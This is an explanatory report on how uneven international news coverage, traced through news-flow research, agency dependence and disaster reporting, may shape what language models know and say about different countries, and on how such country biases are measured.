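# How Uneven Global News Coverage Shapes What Language Models Believe About Different Countries

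## What does it mean for news coverage to shape a model's beliefs about a country?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn about the world mostly from text. That text includes news reports, as well as encyclopaedia entries, blog posts and reference pages that draw on them. News outlets cover a few rich and powerful countries every day, but many others only when there is a war or a flood. Researchers have begun to ask whether this uneven coverage leads models to have less information about rarely covered countries, name them less often, or describe them less favourably.

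For the latest edition of its yearly list of neglected humanitarian crises, the aid organisation CARE (2026) had a monitoring firm go through online articles in five languages from January to September 2025. The crisis in the Central African Republic, where more than 2.4 million people were in need, got 1,532 articles, the fewest of the 43 crises on the list. According to the report's foreword, nearly half of the five million articles in the sample were about Gaza. That is well over a thousand for each article about the Central African Republic.

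A current model can very likely name the capital of the Central African Republic, Bangui, but is much less likely to give the correct number of children the average woman there has. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) put 119 questions about the country to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, most of them about official statistics, and the model got 31.1% right. Across all 54 African countries, it correctly answered 26% of the statistical questions, 96% of those on culture and 98% of those on politics. That question set has no score for a heavily covered country, but the same team also asked a matched set of questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. In English, eight models averaged 20% for Nigeria and 49 to 50% for the other two.

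These results don't show that news coverage caused the gap. The United States is far more present online than the United Kingdom, yet the models scored about the same on both. Afolabi and colleagues suspect that much of the problem is format, because the Nigerian figures sit in tables inside PDF reports, while models train mostly on running prose. Their evidence is correlational and covers only the models' final answers. To show that coverage caused a gap, one has to know what happens between the publication of news and a model's answer.

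### From an event to an answer

Journalists report some events in a country and not others. Their reports, and texts that draw on them, enter the collection of documents that developers use to train a base model. Further training turns the base model into a tuned model, which answers users' questions. For coverage to shape the model's beliefs, a difference in coverage has to persist through every step. Factors unrelated to the news can also create differences at each step.

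The amount of news coverage relative to conflict varies widely between countries. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, divided the number of English-language news articles about each of 22 countries by the number of conflict events there, for 2020 to early 2026. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event, Ukraine 4.21 and Israel 63.9. These ratios describe only the news coverage. Nemkova also tested two models, but without access to their training data, so the study can correlate coverage with the models' outputs but has to infer how the training data connects them.

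The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers collect text from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out material they don't want before training. During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers when the prediction is poor. Over trillions of tokens, this produces a base model that can continue text fluently and has absorbed many facts. If a country rarely appears in the text, few of these adjustments have anything to do with it. Some training text is also generated by other models, so gaps in one model's knowledge of a country can pass to the next. The training data for the open model family *K2-Horizon* (2026), for example, included about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text.

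A base model is awkward to use because it may respond to a question with more questions. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) divides the process of turning a base model into an assistant into two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example prompts paired with example answers, until it answers prompts instead of continuing them. In preference tuning, people or other models rank several answers to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. One way to do this is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train a reward model to score how much people would like an answer to a given prompt. The language model then writes answers, and training pushes it towards high-scoring ones. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the language model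 directly on the ranked answers. All training after pretraining, including these two stages, is called post-training.

None of this checks whether an answer about a country is fair, unless the judges take fairness into account. If they reliably prefer answers that decline to generalise about a nation, the model will learn to decline, whatever it learned in pretraining. The judges need not be human. GPT-4 supplied the preferences for three of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues examined.

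The training stages probably affect different things. The *K2-Horizon* developers credit pretraining with most of a model's knowledge, and *Controllable AI* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as shaping how a model responds more than what it is able to do. If that is right, a model that doesn't know a country's fertility rate most likely has a gap from pretraining, while post-training can do more to change how kindly it speaks of the country, though this still needs to be tested. A finished product may also search the web before it answers, in which case its answer depends partly on today's news as well as the news in its training text.

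The middle of the chain is the easiest part to test by experiment, since researchers can write the training text themselves. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) generated many types of documents, including news articles, that all took a false claim for granted. One claim was that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join BRICS, the group of emerging economies. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents for a single claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. The resulting models often used the false claims in tasks that never mentioned them and maintained them when challenged, though claims that contradicted basic science held up less well. This shows that training text can change a model's beliefs, but not how much uneven coverage does so in pretraining. The model had already been through post-training, and the documents were far more concentrated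 on one claim and more one-sided than ordinary news coverage.

### What "belief" means here

Under Slocum and colleagues' standard for belief, a model should use a claim in related tasks, hold to it under scrutiny, and represent it internally much as it represents true statements. Most research on countries measures far less, usually only the model's outputs. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) points out, for facts about a model's own situation, that behaviour alone cannot show whether the model believes a fact or is going along with what it was told. This report therefore uses "belief" to mean only a stable pattern in what a model outputs about a country, with no claim about a mind behind it. Such patterns come in three kinds.

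Country knowledge is how accurately a model answers factual questions about a country. In a typical prompt, Afolabi and colleagues ask for Nigeria's total fertility rate in 2023. The model's score is the share of such questions for which its answer matches the official figure.

Country salience is how readily a model names a country when the prompt names none. In *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023) gave models the words "I live in" and measured the probability of each country's name coming next. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, made Canada nine times as likely as Pakistan, although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. The researchers divide a country's share of the world's English speakers by the probability the model gives it, and count the country as erased if the ratio is above 3. A country with 6% of the speakers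 and a probability of 1% has a ratio of 6, so it counts as erased.

Country valence is how favourably a model describes or judges a country. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, give a model short stories about two countries. In one story, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace and B shoots it down. A blames a navigation error, and B calls the incursion deliberate. The model must pick the country that acted more justifiably. The score is the logarithm of the probability of one answer minus the logarithm of the probability of the other. A score of 0 means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and +3 means about 20 to 1. To check that the model isn't just picking whichever option comes first, they swap the order of the countries and also ask which one acted *less* justifiably, which should flip the answer if the preference is real.

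News coverage can affect how much accurate information a model has about a country, how readily it mentions the country, and how favorably it judges it, but these effects need not go in the same direction. Years of war reporting, for example, could increase the first two while biasing the model toward negative judgments.

### Direct and indirect tests

In a direct test, researchers ask a model for its view of a country. For example, in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) name two permanent members of the UN Security Council and ask which is more uncooperative. In an indirect test, researchers infer the view from the model's choices, associations or probabilities. For one such test, Choi, Choi and Jang take a resolution that the Council adopted, tell the model that a veto blocked it, and ask which country most likely cast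 the veto. No permanent member voted against any of the resolutions they use, so if the model keeps naming the same member, the pattern comes from the model.

Direct questions and indirect tests are both necessary because post-training teaches models how to handle awkward questions. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a model that rejects the premise when asked whether men are better at leadership, but can still show bias in its word associations, generated text and decisions. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) looks for such bias by adapting a psychological test, the Implicit Association Test, to give the model a list of words to sort between two groups. A version for countries might ask the model to sort "corrupt", "modern" and "peaceful" between Norway and Chad.

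The indirect result is not necessarily a better measure of what a model believes than the direct result. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a long debate among psychologists over what the original test measures. On one account, it picks up statistical regularities in people's surroundings more than personal prejudice. Similarly, a model that links "war" with Syria may only have learned what reporters wrote about. Models can also be inconsistent. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on a false law of gravity, and it used that law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to critique a text that stated it.

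Both sorts of test together can show what tuning did to a gap. The invented scores below show how much more favourably a model treats country A, which gets frequent and positive news coverage, than country B, which gets little. A score of 0 means equal treatment, which is also the right answer in this example.

| Model | Direct test | Indirect test |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| After tuning that corrects | +0.2 | +0.3 |
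| After tuning that masks | +0.2 | +1.9 |
| After tuning that amplifies | +3.1 | +2.8 |
| After tuning that replaces | −1.5 | −1.4 |

Tuning corrects a gap if the gap shrinks on all tests, and masks it if the gap shrinks only on direct tests, so direct tests alone cannot show which has happened. Tuning amplifies a gap if the gap widens. If tuning instils a different preference, here one for B, it replaces what the model learned. The new preference might instead favour a third country, such as the developer's own, which a test comparing only A and B would miss.

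The first row is the hardest to fill in because base models don't reliably answer questions. Bladon and Bent checked how much probability each model placed on the two permitted answers. It was at least 99% for six of their seven base models, but only 0.04% for the base version of Mistral 7B, so that model's apparent preference is close to meaningless. They acknowledge that even when a base model does pick an answer, a score near zero may mean either that it has no preference or that the test failed to bring one out. A model labelled "base" may also have already been trained on instruction-style data. Bladon and Bent excluded the GLM 4 base model from one of their main claims because it behaved as if it had been.

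### Why a gap is not yet an error

Countries differ in population, wealth and conduct, so a model that described them all alike would be wrong about most of them. The table's assumption that equal treatment is correct is therefore often wrong. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 were based on treating groups identically. Their own benchmark includes questions where identical treatment is wrong, such as whether Togo or Sierra Leone had the higher share of Christians in 2010. They distinguish questions of fact, questions of value, and bare associations. Many tests of country bias fall into the last group, which doesn't specify whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it ought to be.

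So a measure needs a baseline, a statement of what an unbiased model would output. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* that anyone who says a model has erased a group must likewise say what the output should have drawn on and what a better output would look like. For example, a summary does not erase people's nationalities if the original document never mentioned them.

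For country knowledge, the right answer is a fairly simple baseline, provided the questions are equally hard for each country. For country salience, researchers have to choose a baseline. Schwöbel and colleagues use English-speaking population, which is reasonable because their models trained on English text, but Pakistan's shortfall against Canada would look even larger if they used total population.

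Country valence is harder still to assess. Choi and colleagues distinguish bias as distance from the real world from bias as distance from an ideal one. For international relations they choose the real world, so each country gets its own baseline. This works well when they ask a model to vote as a given country would, since the actual votes are on record. No such record exists for which country is more uncooperative, so they build a substitute from voting behaviour. A critic could fairly object that a vote against a resolution is sometimes obstruction and sometimes good judgement, and that the substitute does not distinguish the two.

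Measuring coverage also requires a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change how countries rank. Ukraine had more articles than any other country in Nemkova's data, about 1.1 million, but it also had the most conflict events, 266,664. Ranked by articles per event, it falls to the middle of the list, below Lebanon and Iran. Poland, with hardly any conflict events, ranks among the most heavily covered countries, largely because of reporting on refugees from the war in Ukraine. The database of conflict events also relies partly on press reports and misses more events where the press has little access. The neglected countries have therefore probably seen more violence than the count shows, which would make the real gap in coverage wider than the measured one.

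## Which countries does the world's news cover, and why?

In 1995 and 2015, researchers who counted foreign news in many countries' media found that about 15% of it concerned the United States and no more than 8% concerned any other country. Research on news flow, the pattern of which countries' media report on which others, tries to explain such differences. It covers only the first step of the chain, from events to published reports. Nearly all of it is correlational, because researchers can't randomly assign wars, wealth or neighbours to countries.

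### What turns an event into news

Much of this research goes back to *The Structure of Foreign News* (Galtung and Ruge, 1965). The two peace researchers collected 1,262 cuttings from four Oslo newspapers about crises in the Congo and Cuba in the summer of 1960 and in Cyprus in the spring of 1964. They compared the world to a vast number of radio stations all broadcasting at once. Nobody can listen to all of them, and Galtung and Ruge proposed twelve factors to explain which events get noticed.

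| Factor | An event is more likely to become news if... |
|---|---|
| Frequency | it unfolds between one issue and the next, as a murder does and economic development does not |
| Threshold | it is large, or suddenly gets larger |
| Unambiguity | its meaning is clear |
| Meaningfulness | it happens somewhere culturally close, or affects the reader |
| Consonance | it fits what people expect or want |
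| Unexpectedness | it is rare or unforeseen |
| Continuity | the story is already in the news |
| Composition | it balances the other news of the day |
| Elite nations | it involves a powerful country |
| Elite people | it involves powerful or famous people |
| Persons | a reporter can tell it as the act of particular individuals |
| Negativity | its consequences are bad |

They expected the first eight to work much the same way in every culture, because these depend on how people perceive things. They were less sure how far the last four applied outside the north-western part of the world.

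Galtung and Ruge gave two reasons why elite nations get more attention. The actions of powerful countries usually have larger consequences for everyone else, at least in the short term. Elites also serve as stand-ins for people in general. Much of a report on a king's birthday would be true of anyone's birthday, but an editor would have no obvious way to pick an ordinary person to write about instead. Galtung and Ruge thought the same applied to nations.

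An event doesn't need all twelve factors to become news. The more it has, the more likely it is to be covered, and a high score on one factor can make up for a low score on another. Newspapers in Europe and the United States rarely have a reason to mention Nepal, because it is poor and far away. The 2015 earthquake was violent, unexpected and deadly enough to make up for that. This example comes from Grasland's *International news flows theory revisited through a space-time interaction model* (2020).

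Galtung and Ruge used the Oslo cuttings mainly to check whether one factor compensates for another, which is only a small part of the theory. They did not measure how much coverage each country gets in general. Top Congolese leaders, for example, appeared in 47% of the news items on the Congo crisis and top Belgian leaders in 15%, while ordinary Belgians appeared slightly more often than ordinary Congolese. This fits the idea that a culturally distant country gets into the news through its leaders. However, July 1960 was the Congo's first month of independence and its leaders were central to the crisis, so they would probably have dominated the reports anyway.

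A more basic problem is that cuttings contain only the events that became news. Finding out what editors select for also requires knowing which events they left out. *International News*, a later article in the same journal, criticised most tests of the theory for this omission, and added that the theory as a whole may be impossible to disprove. Peterson came closer to an adequate test in 1981. Grasland believes it is the only test of all twelve factors together. *The Times* of London had reported only 15% of the 5,466 events, and events with more of the factors were more likely to be reported.

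### News agencies and the dispute at UNESCO

The four Oslo newspapers used hardly any reporting of their own from the three crises and relied instead on news agencies, which gather news and supply it to other media. Galtung and Ruge estimated that about 87% of what the newspapers printed on the crises came from four foreign agencies: Associated Press (AP) and United Press International in the United States, Reuters in Britain and Agence France-Presse (AFP) in France.

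News agencies add steps between an event and a reader. A story may pass through seven or eight people or offices, and Galtung and Ruge supposed that each selects by much the same factors. If so, a small disadvantage grows with each step. If a story from one country has an 80% chance of surviving each of seven steps, and a story from another country has a 60% chance, about 21% of the first country's stories reach the reader, but only about 3% of the second's.

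Newspapers and broadcasters still depend on agencies for foreign news, largely because a subscription is far cheaper than a foreign bureau. According to research reviewed in *Which World Gets Covered?* (da Silva and Han, 2026), AFP, AP and Reuters remain the dominant producers of world news. Few national newspapers can gather much foreign news themselves, television networks have cut back their foreign reporting since the 1980s, and the move online has increased the dependence on agencies further. The agencies' main customers are in rich countries, so the agencies have a reason to report what interests people there.

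In the 1970s developing countries complained at UNESCO, the United Nations' educational, scientific and cultural organisation, that news flowed mostly one way, and that Western agencies reported too little about them and distorted what they did report. They called for a New World Information and Communication Order. A UNESCO commission under the Irish politician Seán MacBride accepted much of the complaint, and its 1980 report, *Many Voices, One World*, recommended reducing the imbalance and strengthening national media. Western governments and press associations objected to any control over news content, and feared that governments would use "balance" as an excuse for it. The commission itself had opposed licensing journalists. The United States left UNESCO at the end of 1984 and the United Kingdom a year later, partly over this dispute.

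Wu (2003) recounts in *Homogeneity around the World?* that the argument then died down without settling much. Developing countries set up exchanges to share their own news, but political interference, poor copy and technical problems held these back, and their media still relied mainly on Western agencies. So the press-freedom objection had some basis, and counts of foreign news suggest that the complaint about imbalance did too.

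### Counting foreign news

During the dispute, UNESCO asked an international association of media researchers to measure what the media carried. UNESCO's *Foreign News in the Media* (1985) reports the results for 29 countries. Teams under Annabelle Sreberny-Mohammadi followed one week of news in 1979, counted the foreign stories and read them for what they left out. The researchers published differing interpretations of the same data, according to the *Background Notes* to a later project, which date the study to 1978.

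The *Project Proposal* for that later, larger project called for a two-week sample of September 1995 news from media throughout the world and from the major agencies. Wu used the results from 44 countries, 29 of them developing, and counted how often each of 210 countries was the main country in a foreign news story.

Grasland's count for 2015 covers a whole year but fewer places. It includes about 320,000 stories from the international news feeds of 31 daily newspapers. A story about several countries counts partly towards each. Every newspaper gets equal weight in every week, so the 55,573 stories from *The Guardian* do not outweigh the 2,095 from Zimbabwe's *Chronicle*.

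| Rank | Wu, September 1995 | Grasland, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States 15.6% | United States 15.2% |
| 2 | France 7.8% | France 6.1% |
| 3 | United Kingdom 6.9% | United Kingdom 4.3% |
| 4 | Russia 5.2% | Syria 3.9% |
| 5 | China 4.9% | Greece 3.9% |
| 6 | Bosnia 4.8% | Russia 3.7% |
| 7 | Germany 3.2% | China 3.5% |
| 8 | Japan 2.5% | Germany 2.8% |
| 9 | Italy 2.4% | Turkey 2.1% |
| 10 | Israel 1.9% | Israel 2.0% |

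Ten countries took 55% of foreign coverage in the first count and 48% in the second, but the samples are too different for the drop to mean much. Both top-ten lists mix powerful countries with countries in crisis. In September 1995, NATO was taking military action in Bosnia and France was testing nuclear weapons in the Pacific. In 2015, Greece was close to leaving the euro. It got more than three times as much coverage that year as Nigeria, although Nigeria has over ten times as many people.

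Elad Segev and Menahem Blondheim (2013) studied 35 popular news websites in ten languages over two years, and also found that the United States was by far the most prominent country on all but the French and Arabic sites. CARE's figures for 2025 show that coverage is still concentrated on a few crises, but they leave out ordinary news, so they can't show whether the United States' share of coverage has changed.

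Wu also tested what predicts a country's share of coverage. The strongest predictor by far was its trade with the country reporting the news. The final model explained 19% of the variation in coverage, and trade accounted for almost 18 of those 19 percentage points. Population, the presence of news agencies and geographical closeness together added about one point. Area, a common language, colonial ties and press freedom did not enter the final model. Media in developed countries also gave more coverage to countries with larger economies, while population and distance predicted coverage only in developing countries' media. An earlier analysis by Wu of 38 countries also found that trade was the best predictor in most of them.

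The small effect of agencies in this model may understate their influence. Wu measured whether AP, AFP, Reuters or CNN had people stationed in a country. If the agencies influence every newspaper in the same direction, that measure would miss most of their influence. The model is also better suited to ordinary countries than to the United States, because Wu had to drop a few countries with outsized coverage to keep them from distorting the statistics.

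### A gravity model of the news

Wu takes the result to mean that economic interest drives foreign news. Grasland objects to using trade as an explanation. Large countries and close neighbours trade more, so trade partly reflects size and distance. People also need to know something about a country before they do business there, so news may cause trade as well as result from it. Grasland therefore left out trade, migration, tourism, wars and disasters, and used only characteristics that change little over decades, plus a term for recent coverage.

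The model borrows its form from Newton's law of gravity, in which the attraction between two bodies grows with their masses and shrinks with the distance between them. Geographers and economists have long used such models for migration and trade. The linguist George Zipf applied one to news in the *Chicago Tribune* and *The New York Times* as early as 1946. In Grasland's version, the number of stories one can expect a newspaper to publish about a country in a given week is

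$$\text{stories} = N \cdot S \cdot E \cdot R \cdot C$$

Here $N$ is the number of foreign stories the newspaper publishes that week. The other terms determine how many of them go to the country in question:

- $S$ is the country's size, calculated as $\text{area}^{\alpha_1} \times \text{density}^{\alpha_2} \times \text{income}^{\alpha_3}$. Density is people per square kilometre, and income is economic output per person.
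- $E$ is elite status. It multiplies coverage by one constant for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, by another for the other countries in the G20 group of large economies, and by a third for the Vatican.
- $R$ is relatedness, calculated as $(1/\text{distance})^{\gamma_1}$ and multiplied by a constant if the two countries share a language. Distance runs from capital to capital.
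- $C$ is continuity. It multiplies coverage by a constant if the newspaper published at least a minimum number of stories about the country in the previous week.

To see how the terms combine, take two invented countries with the same area and population. Country A has ten times B's income per person and is 1,000 km from the newspaper's country, where B is 8,000 km away. A also shares the newspaper's language and has a permanent seat on the Security Council, and B has neither. With the values that Grasland estimated from the 2015 stories, A's advantages are:

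| A's advantage over B | Calculation | Effect on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the income per person | $10^{0.184}$ | × 1.53 |
| One eighth of the distance | $8^{0.333}$ | × 2.00 |
| Common language | $e^{0.331}$ | × 1.39 |
| Permanent seat | $e^{0.633}$ | × 1.88 |

These factors multiply to about 8, so if B gets one story in a typical week, A gets about eight. If the newspaper also wrote about A but not B the week before, the continuity term multiplies that ratio by 6.2, and A gets about 49 stories for every one about B.

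In the model, doubling a country's population without changing its area or income per person raises its coverage by 47%. Doubling both area and population raises it by 42%, so large countries get more coverage in total but less per inhabitant. Doubling income per person adds only 14%, and a seat in the G20 adds 8% for countries outside the Security Council's permanent five. Grasland added a constant for the Vatican after noticing that the model badly underestimated its coverage. The constant is large, about 175, mostly because the rest of the model predicts almost no news from a state of less than half a square kilometre.

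Continuity has the largest effect apart from the Vatican's. Editors may stay with a story because they have already started on it, as Galtung and Ruge proposed. But wars and debt crises also last longer than a week, so they would produce the same pattern even if editors judged each week afresh. Including continuity in the model probably makes the other effects look smaller than they are, since wealth and closeness also help a country get into the previous week's news.

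Wu and Grasland both find that rich, large and nearby countries get more coverage. They disagree mainly about which of several correlated characteristics explains this, and neither study can show whether editors respond to trade itself or to characteristics correlated with it.

### Differences between newspapers

All 31 newspapers publish in English, French or Spanish, and only three come from Asia or Africa. Their coverage still varied, and when Grasland estimated the model separately for each newspaper, they fell into four groups. Six English-language newspapers, from Britain, Australia, India and Malta, favoured powerful countries and former parts of the British Empire. Four from Spain, Chile and Mexico covered the world broadly but leaned towards Spanish-speaking countries. A third group, which included most of the North American newspapers, the *Financial Times* and *China Daily*, paid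 particular attention to China, Russia and other large emerging powers, and language had little effect on which countries they covered. The rest, which included most of the French- and Spanish-language titles and some from small or poor countries, concentrated on their neighbours.

Newspapers in countries such as Bolivia and Zimbabwe report on nearby places that American and British newspapers seldom mention. A collection of text with many American and British newspapers but few from Bolivia or Zimbabwe would therefore contain less about those regions than a more balanced collection with the same number of stories.

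Outlets in the same country differ too, partly along political lines. Da Silva and Han analysed about 426,000 English-language articles published between October 2016 and March 2024 by 324 outlets in 26 countries. A language model labelled the articles' positions on economic questions such as taxes and regulation, and cultural ones such as immigration and national identity. The researchers averaged these labels for each outlet and located the places its articles mentioned.

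Culturally conservative outlets focused more on their own countries, while economically right-wing outlets focused less on them. For each standard deviation that an outlet was more culturally conservative, the domestic share of the places it covered was 2.6 to 5.2 percentage points higher, depending on the statistical model. For each standard deviation further to the economic right, that share was 5.5 to 10.8 points lower. Culturally conservative outlets also covered foreign places closer to home, while economically right-wing outlets covered ones farther away.

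Da Silva and Han attribute this to how outlets define the community they write for. A culturally conservative outlet centres on the nation, while a free-market one treats distant markets as part of its readers' world. The data also fit a simpler explanation, which is that financial newspapers are likely to score as economically right-wing and have to cover foreign markets whatever their politics. The researchers checked whether outlets were local, tabloid or publicly owned, but checking for business newspapers would have been more relevant.

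### When one event overrides the rules

Grasland also estimated the model separately for each of the 52 weeks of 2015. Distance reduced coverage every week, but the other effects sometimes weakened or reversed. In the week of 9 March, when newspapers were reporting on Cyclone Pam in Vanuatu, a country's size mattered much less than usual. In the weeks of the Nepal earthquake and its first major aftershock, the effect of wealth turned negative, so poorer countries got more coverage than otherwise similar richer ones. Events in powerful countries instead make coverage fit the model better. The attacks in Paris in January and November did so because the model already predicted that France would rank high.

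Coverage of one country can also reduce coverage of another. Östgaard, writing in the same journal issue as Galtung and Ruge, described news stories as competing for limited attention. Yemen in 2015 may be an example. Houthi fighters seized the presidential compound in January, and a Saudi-led coalition intervened in March. Most of the newspapers stopped reporting on the war regularly soon after the Nepal earthquake in April. The timing fits Östgaard's idea, although interest in a long war often fades even without a competing disaster.

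Similar bursts show up in a much larger set of countries. *What We Read, What We Search* (Kwak, An and colleagues, 2018) used Google News and Google search data to compare what media and the public in 193 countries paid attention to between March 2016 and April 2017. The two usually differed. They converged markedly only in June 2016, around Britain's vote to leave the European Union, and in July, around the truck attack in Nice.

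### Who covers whom

A country's total coverage doesn't show which countries that coverage comes from. Kwak and An (2017), in *Multiplex Media Attention and Disregard Network among 129 Countries*, mapped media attention between countries over 212 days in 2016. They drew a link from one country to another if the second was among the ten topics that the first country's media mentioned most on any day. Only 15.6% of these links ran both ways, compared with 22.1% of follower links on Twitter.

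News attention mostly goes up a hierarchy of countries. Media in small countries cover a regional power such as Germany, Saudi Arabia or China, as well as the United States and the United Kingdom. Media in the regional powers cover the United States and the United Kingdom, but their own countries get less attention in return. The United States was a major focus of foreign coverage in 53 countries, but its media did not show comparable interest in them. In an example from Kwak and colleagues, Algerian media give significant attention to France and the United States, and French media give it to the United States, but US media do not give it to either Algeria or France.

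News outlets in small countries also had some of the broadest foreign coverage, with French Polynesia, Finland and Switzerland at the top. Kwak and An suggest that rewriting agency reports is the cheapest way to fill a newspaper in a small market. If so, this broad coverage mostly repeats the agencies' choices about what to report.

Media in former colonies often still follow the country that ruled them. About two thirds of colonial pairs with any significant attention between them showed this one-sided dependence. Grasland found that colonial history added nothing to a model that already included distance and language. The results are compatible, because a former colony often shares a language with its old ruler, and that alone might account for the coverage. Trade does not fully explain coverage either. The United Kingdom was the second-largest buyer of Turkish goods, yet British and Turkish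 media tended to disregard each other's countries even when media elsewhere were covering them heavily.

In the 193-country data, media attention to foreign countries was uneven. The median Gini coefficient was 0.80, on a scale from 0, where every foreign country gets the same amount of attention, to 1, where a single country gets all of it. In 64 of the 193 countries, the United States got more attention than any other foreign country. European media gave African countries only 4% of their foreign attention, and media in the Americas gave them 5%. Even African media gave other African countries just 19%.

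Searches were spread much more evenly across countries than news coverage was, with a median Gini coefficient of 0.37, and 31% of Africans' searches about foreign countries concerned other African countries. This suggests that editors are not simply giving readers what they want. But the real difference is probably smaller than the measured one. The news data include only the hundred most popular topics in a country each day, which leaves out rarely mentioned countries, while Kwak and colleagues added one to the search figures to avoid zeros, which makes them look more even.

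The researchers also tested whether coverage of a country predicts later searches for it, or the reverse. Prediction ran only from searches to coverage in 5,817 pairs of countries, only from coverage to searches in 2,594, and both ways in 6,698. A good many of these links could be chance, because the researchers tried fourteen time lags for each of 37,056 pairs and counted a pair if any lag passed the usual 5% threshold. The counts are therefore only tentative evidence that editors follow their readers.

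### Countries that cover themselves

News-flow studies leave out domestic news by design, but it can make up most of a collection of news articles. In the English-language articles da Silva and Han studied, 55% of the 2.76 million places mentioned were in the outlet's own country. The United States had by far the most of this domestic coverage, followed by the United Kingdom, Ireland and India.

Domestic reporting gives English-speaking countries an advantage in English text, regardless of how foreign editors rank them. India, for example, got only 1.3% of foreign coverage in Grasland's count, about the same as Afghanistan, but its large English-language press reports on it every day. A country whose press publishes in Amharic or Khmer depends far more on foreign reporters and agencies for its coverage in English.

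## How does the news portray the countries it covers, and does that shape what readers think?

A country can appear in the news often but for only one or two reasons. *Priming or Framing* (Brewer, Graf and Willnat, 2003) reports that *The New York Times* mentioned Colombia in 530 stories in 1999, and 34% of those also mentioned illegal drugs, compared with 12% of the stories that mentioned Mexico. Libya appeared in 180 stories, 27% of which mentioned terrorism, compared with 11% of the 831 stories that mentioned Iran. These counts come from keyword searches, so they show which subjects came up alongside a country but not how favourable the stories were.

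A count of stories also can't show whether news about a country is negative because the coverage is slanted or because bad things happen there. Disasters make this easier to study, since databases and hazard maps record them whether or not newspapers report them.

### Which disasters make the news

In May 1999 a storm killed 278 people in India. On the same day a student shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting extensively and ignored the storm. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, they had covered an Indian storm that killed 250.

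Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, searched an archive of the evening news on ABC, CBS, NBC and CNN for coverage of 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. They counted a disaster as covered if a story named both the country and the type of disaster between two days before it struck and 40 days after. By this measure, about one in ten disasters was covered.

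They then estimated how the chance of coverage depended on the number of people killed and affected, the region, the type of disaster and the date. From this they worked out how many deaths different disasters needed for an equal chance of coverage. For every death in a European disaster, a similar disaster had to kill 3 people in South and Central America, 43 in Asia, 45 in Africa and 91 in the Pacific. The differences between types were larger still:

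| Type of disaster | Share covered | Deaths needed to match one death in a volcanic eruption |
|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 30% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 33% | 2 |
| Fire | 14% | 12 |
| Storm | 14% | 280 |
| Flood | 9% | 674 |
| Landslide | 7% | 882 |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 |
| Cold wave | 6% | 3,150 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 |

These ratios are much less precise than they look. In the model, each tenfold increase in deaths adds a fixed amount to the chance of coverage, so a small error in that chance becomes a large error in deaths. The networks were 21 percentage points less likely to cover an African disaster than a similar European one, with a standard error of 4 points. Changing the gap by 4 points would roughly halve or double the figure of 45. The last row of the table is especially rough, as it rests on only 38 food shortages. (The paper's introduction attributes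 that ratio to droughts, but the detailed results give droughts 2,395.)

The general pattern is still clear, and it affects a country's image as well as its share of the news. If American viewers see fairly minor disasters from Europe but only the deadliest ones from Africa or the Pacific, they get a more extreme selection of events from the poorer regions.

*Understanding News Geography and Major Determinants of Global News Coverage of Disasters* (Kwak and An, 2014) looks beyond American television, which might simply reflect American tastes. It uses a database that monitors news in over 100 languages to count the countries whose media reported each of 195,513 disasters between April 2013 and July 2014. The median disaster was reported in one country. Media in different regions also paid attention to different disasters. The correlation between North American and sub-Saharan African attention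 was only 0.018, and no two regions had a correlation above 0.28.

Disasters in politically unstable countries reached the media of more countries than similar disasters in stable ones. Kwak and An connect this to an old complaint that Western media pick out crises in unstable countries and so reinforce a stereotype, but they did not analyse Western media separately. The best predictor of coverage was whether AFP, AP or Reuters had reported the disaster, which explained 18% of the variation, more than twice as much as all the characteristics of the country and the disaster together. Some of that must be because the agencies choose disasters that would interest many countries anyway.

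For *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands*, Madureira, Niekler and colleagues (2026) collected 54,806 articles from the German press about landslides abroad, published between 2000 and 2024. A language model picked out the relevant articles and identified the countries. The researchers then grouped articles about landslides in the same country into 4,567 "news events", each ending when five days passed without another article. They compared these events with the landslides in an international disaster database and with the number that a World Bank hazard model predicts.

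| Continent | German news events | Recorded landslides | Predicted landslides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 35.9% | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Asia | 31.7% | 53.1% | 57.5% |
| Americas | 23.4% | 27.1% | 25.7% |
| Africa | 6.3% | 9.4% | 4.2% |
| Oceania | 2.6% | 2.8% | 4.6% |

Europe gets more than four times its share of landslide coverage in German newspapers, whether that share is based on the disaster database or the hazard model. The database leaves out many small landslides, and Madureira and colleagues think German newspapers may well report minor ones nearby, such as a rockfall that blocks a road. That can't be the whole explanation, because the hazard model has no minimum size for landslides and gives Europe only 8%.

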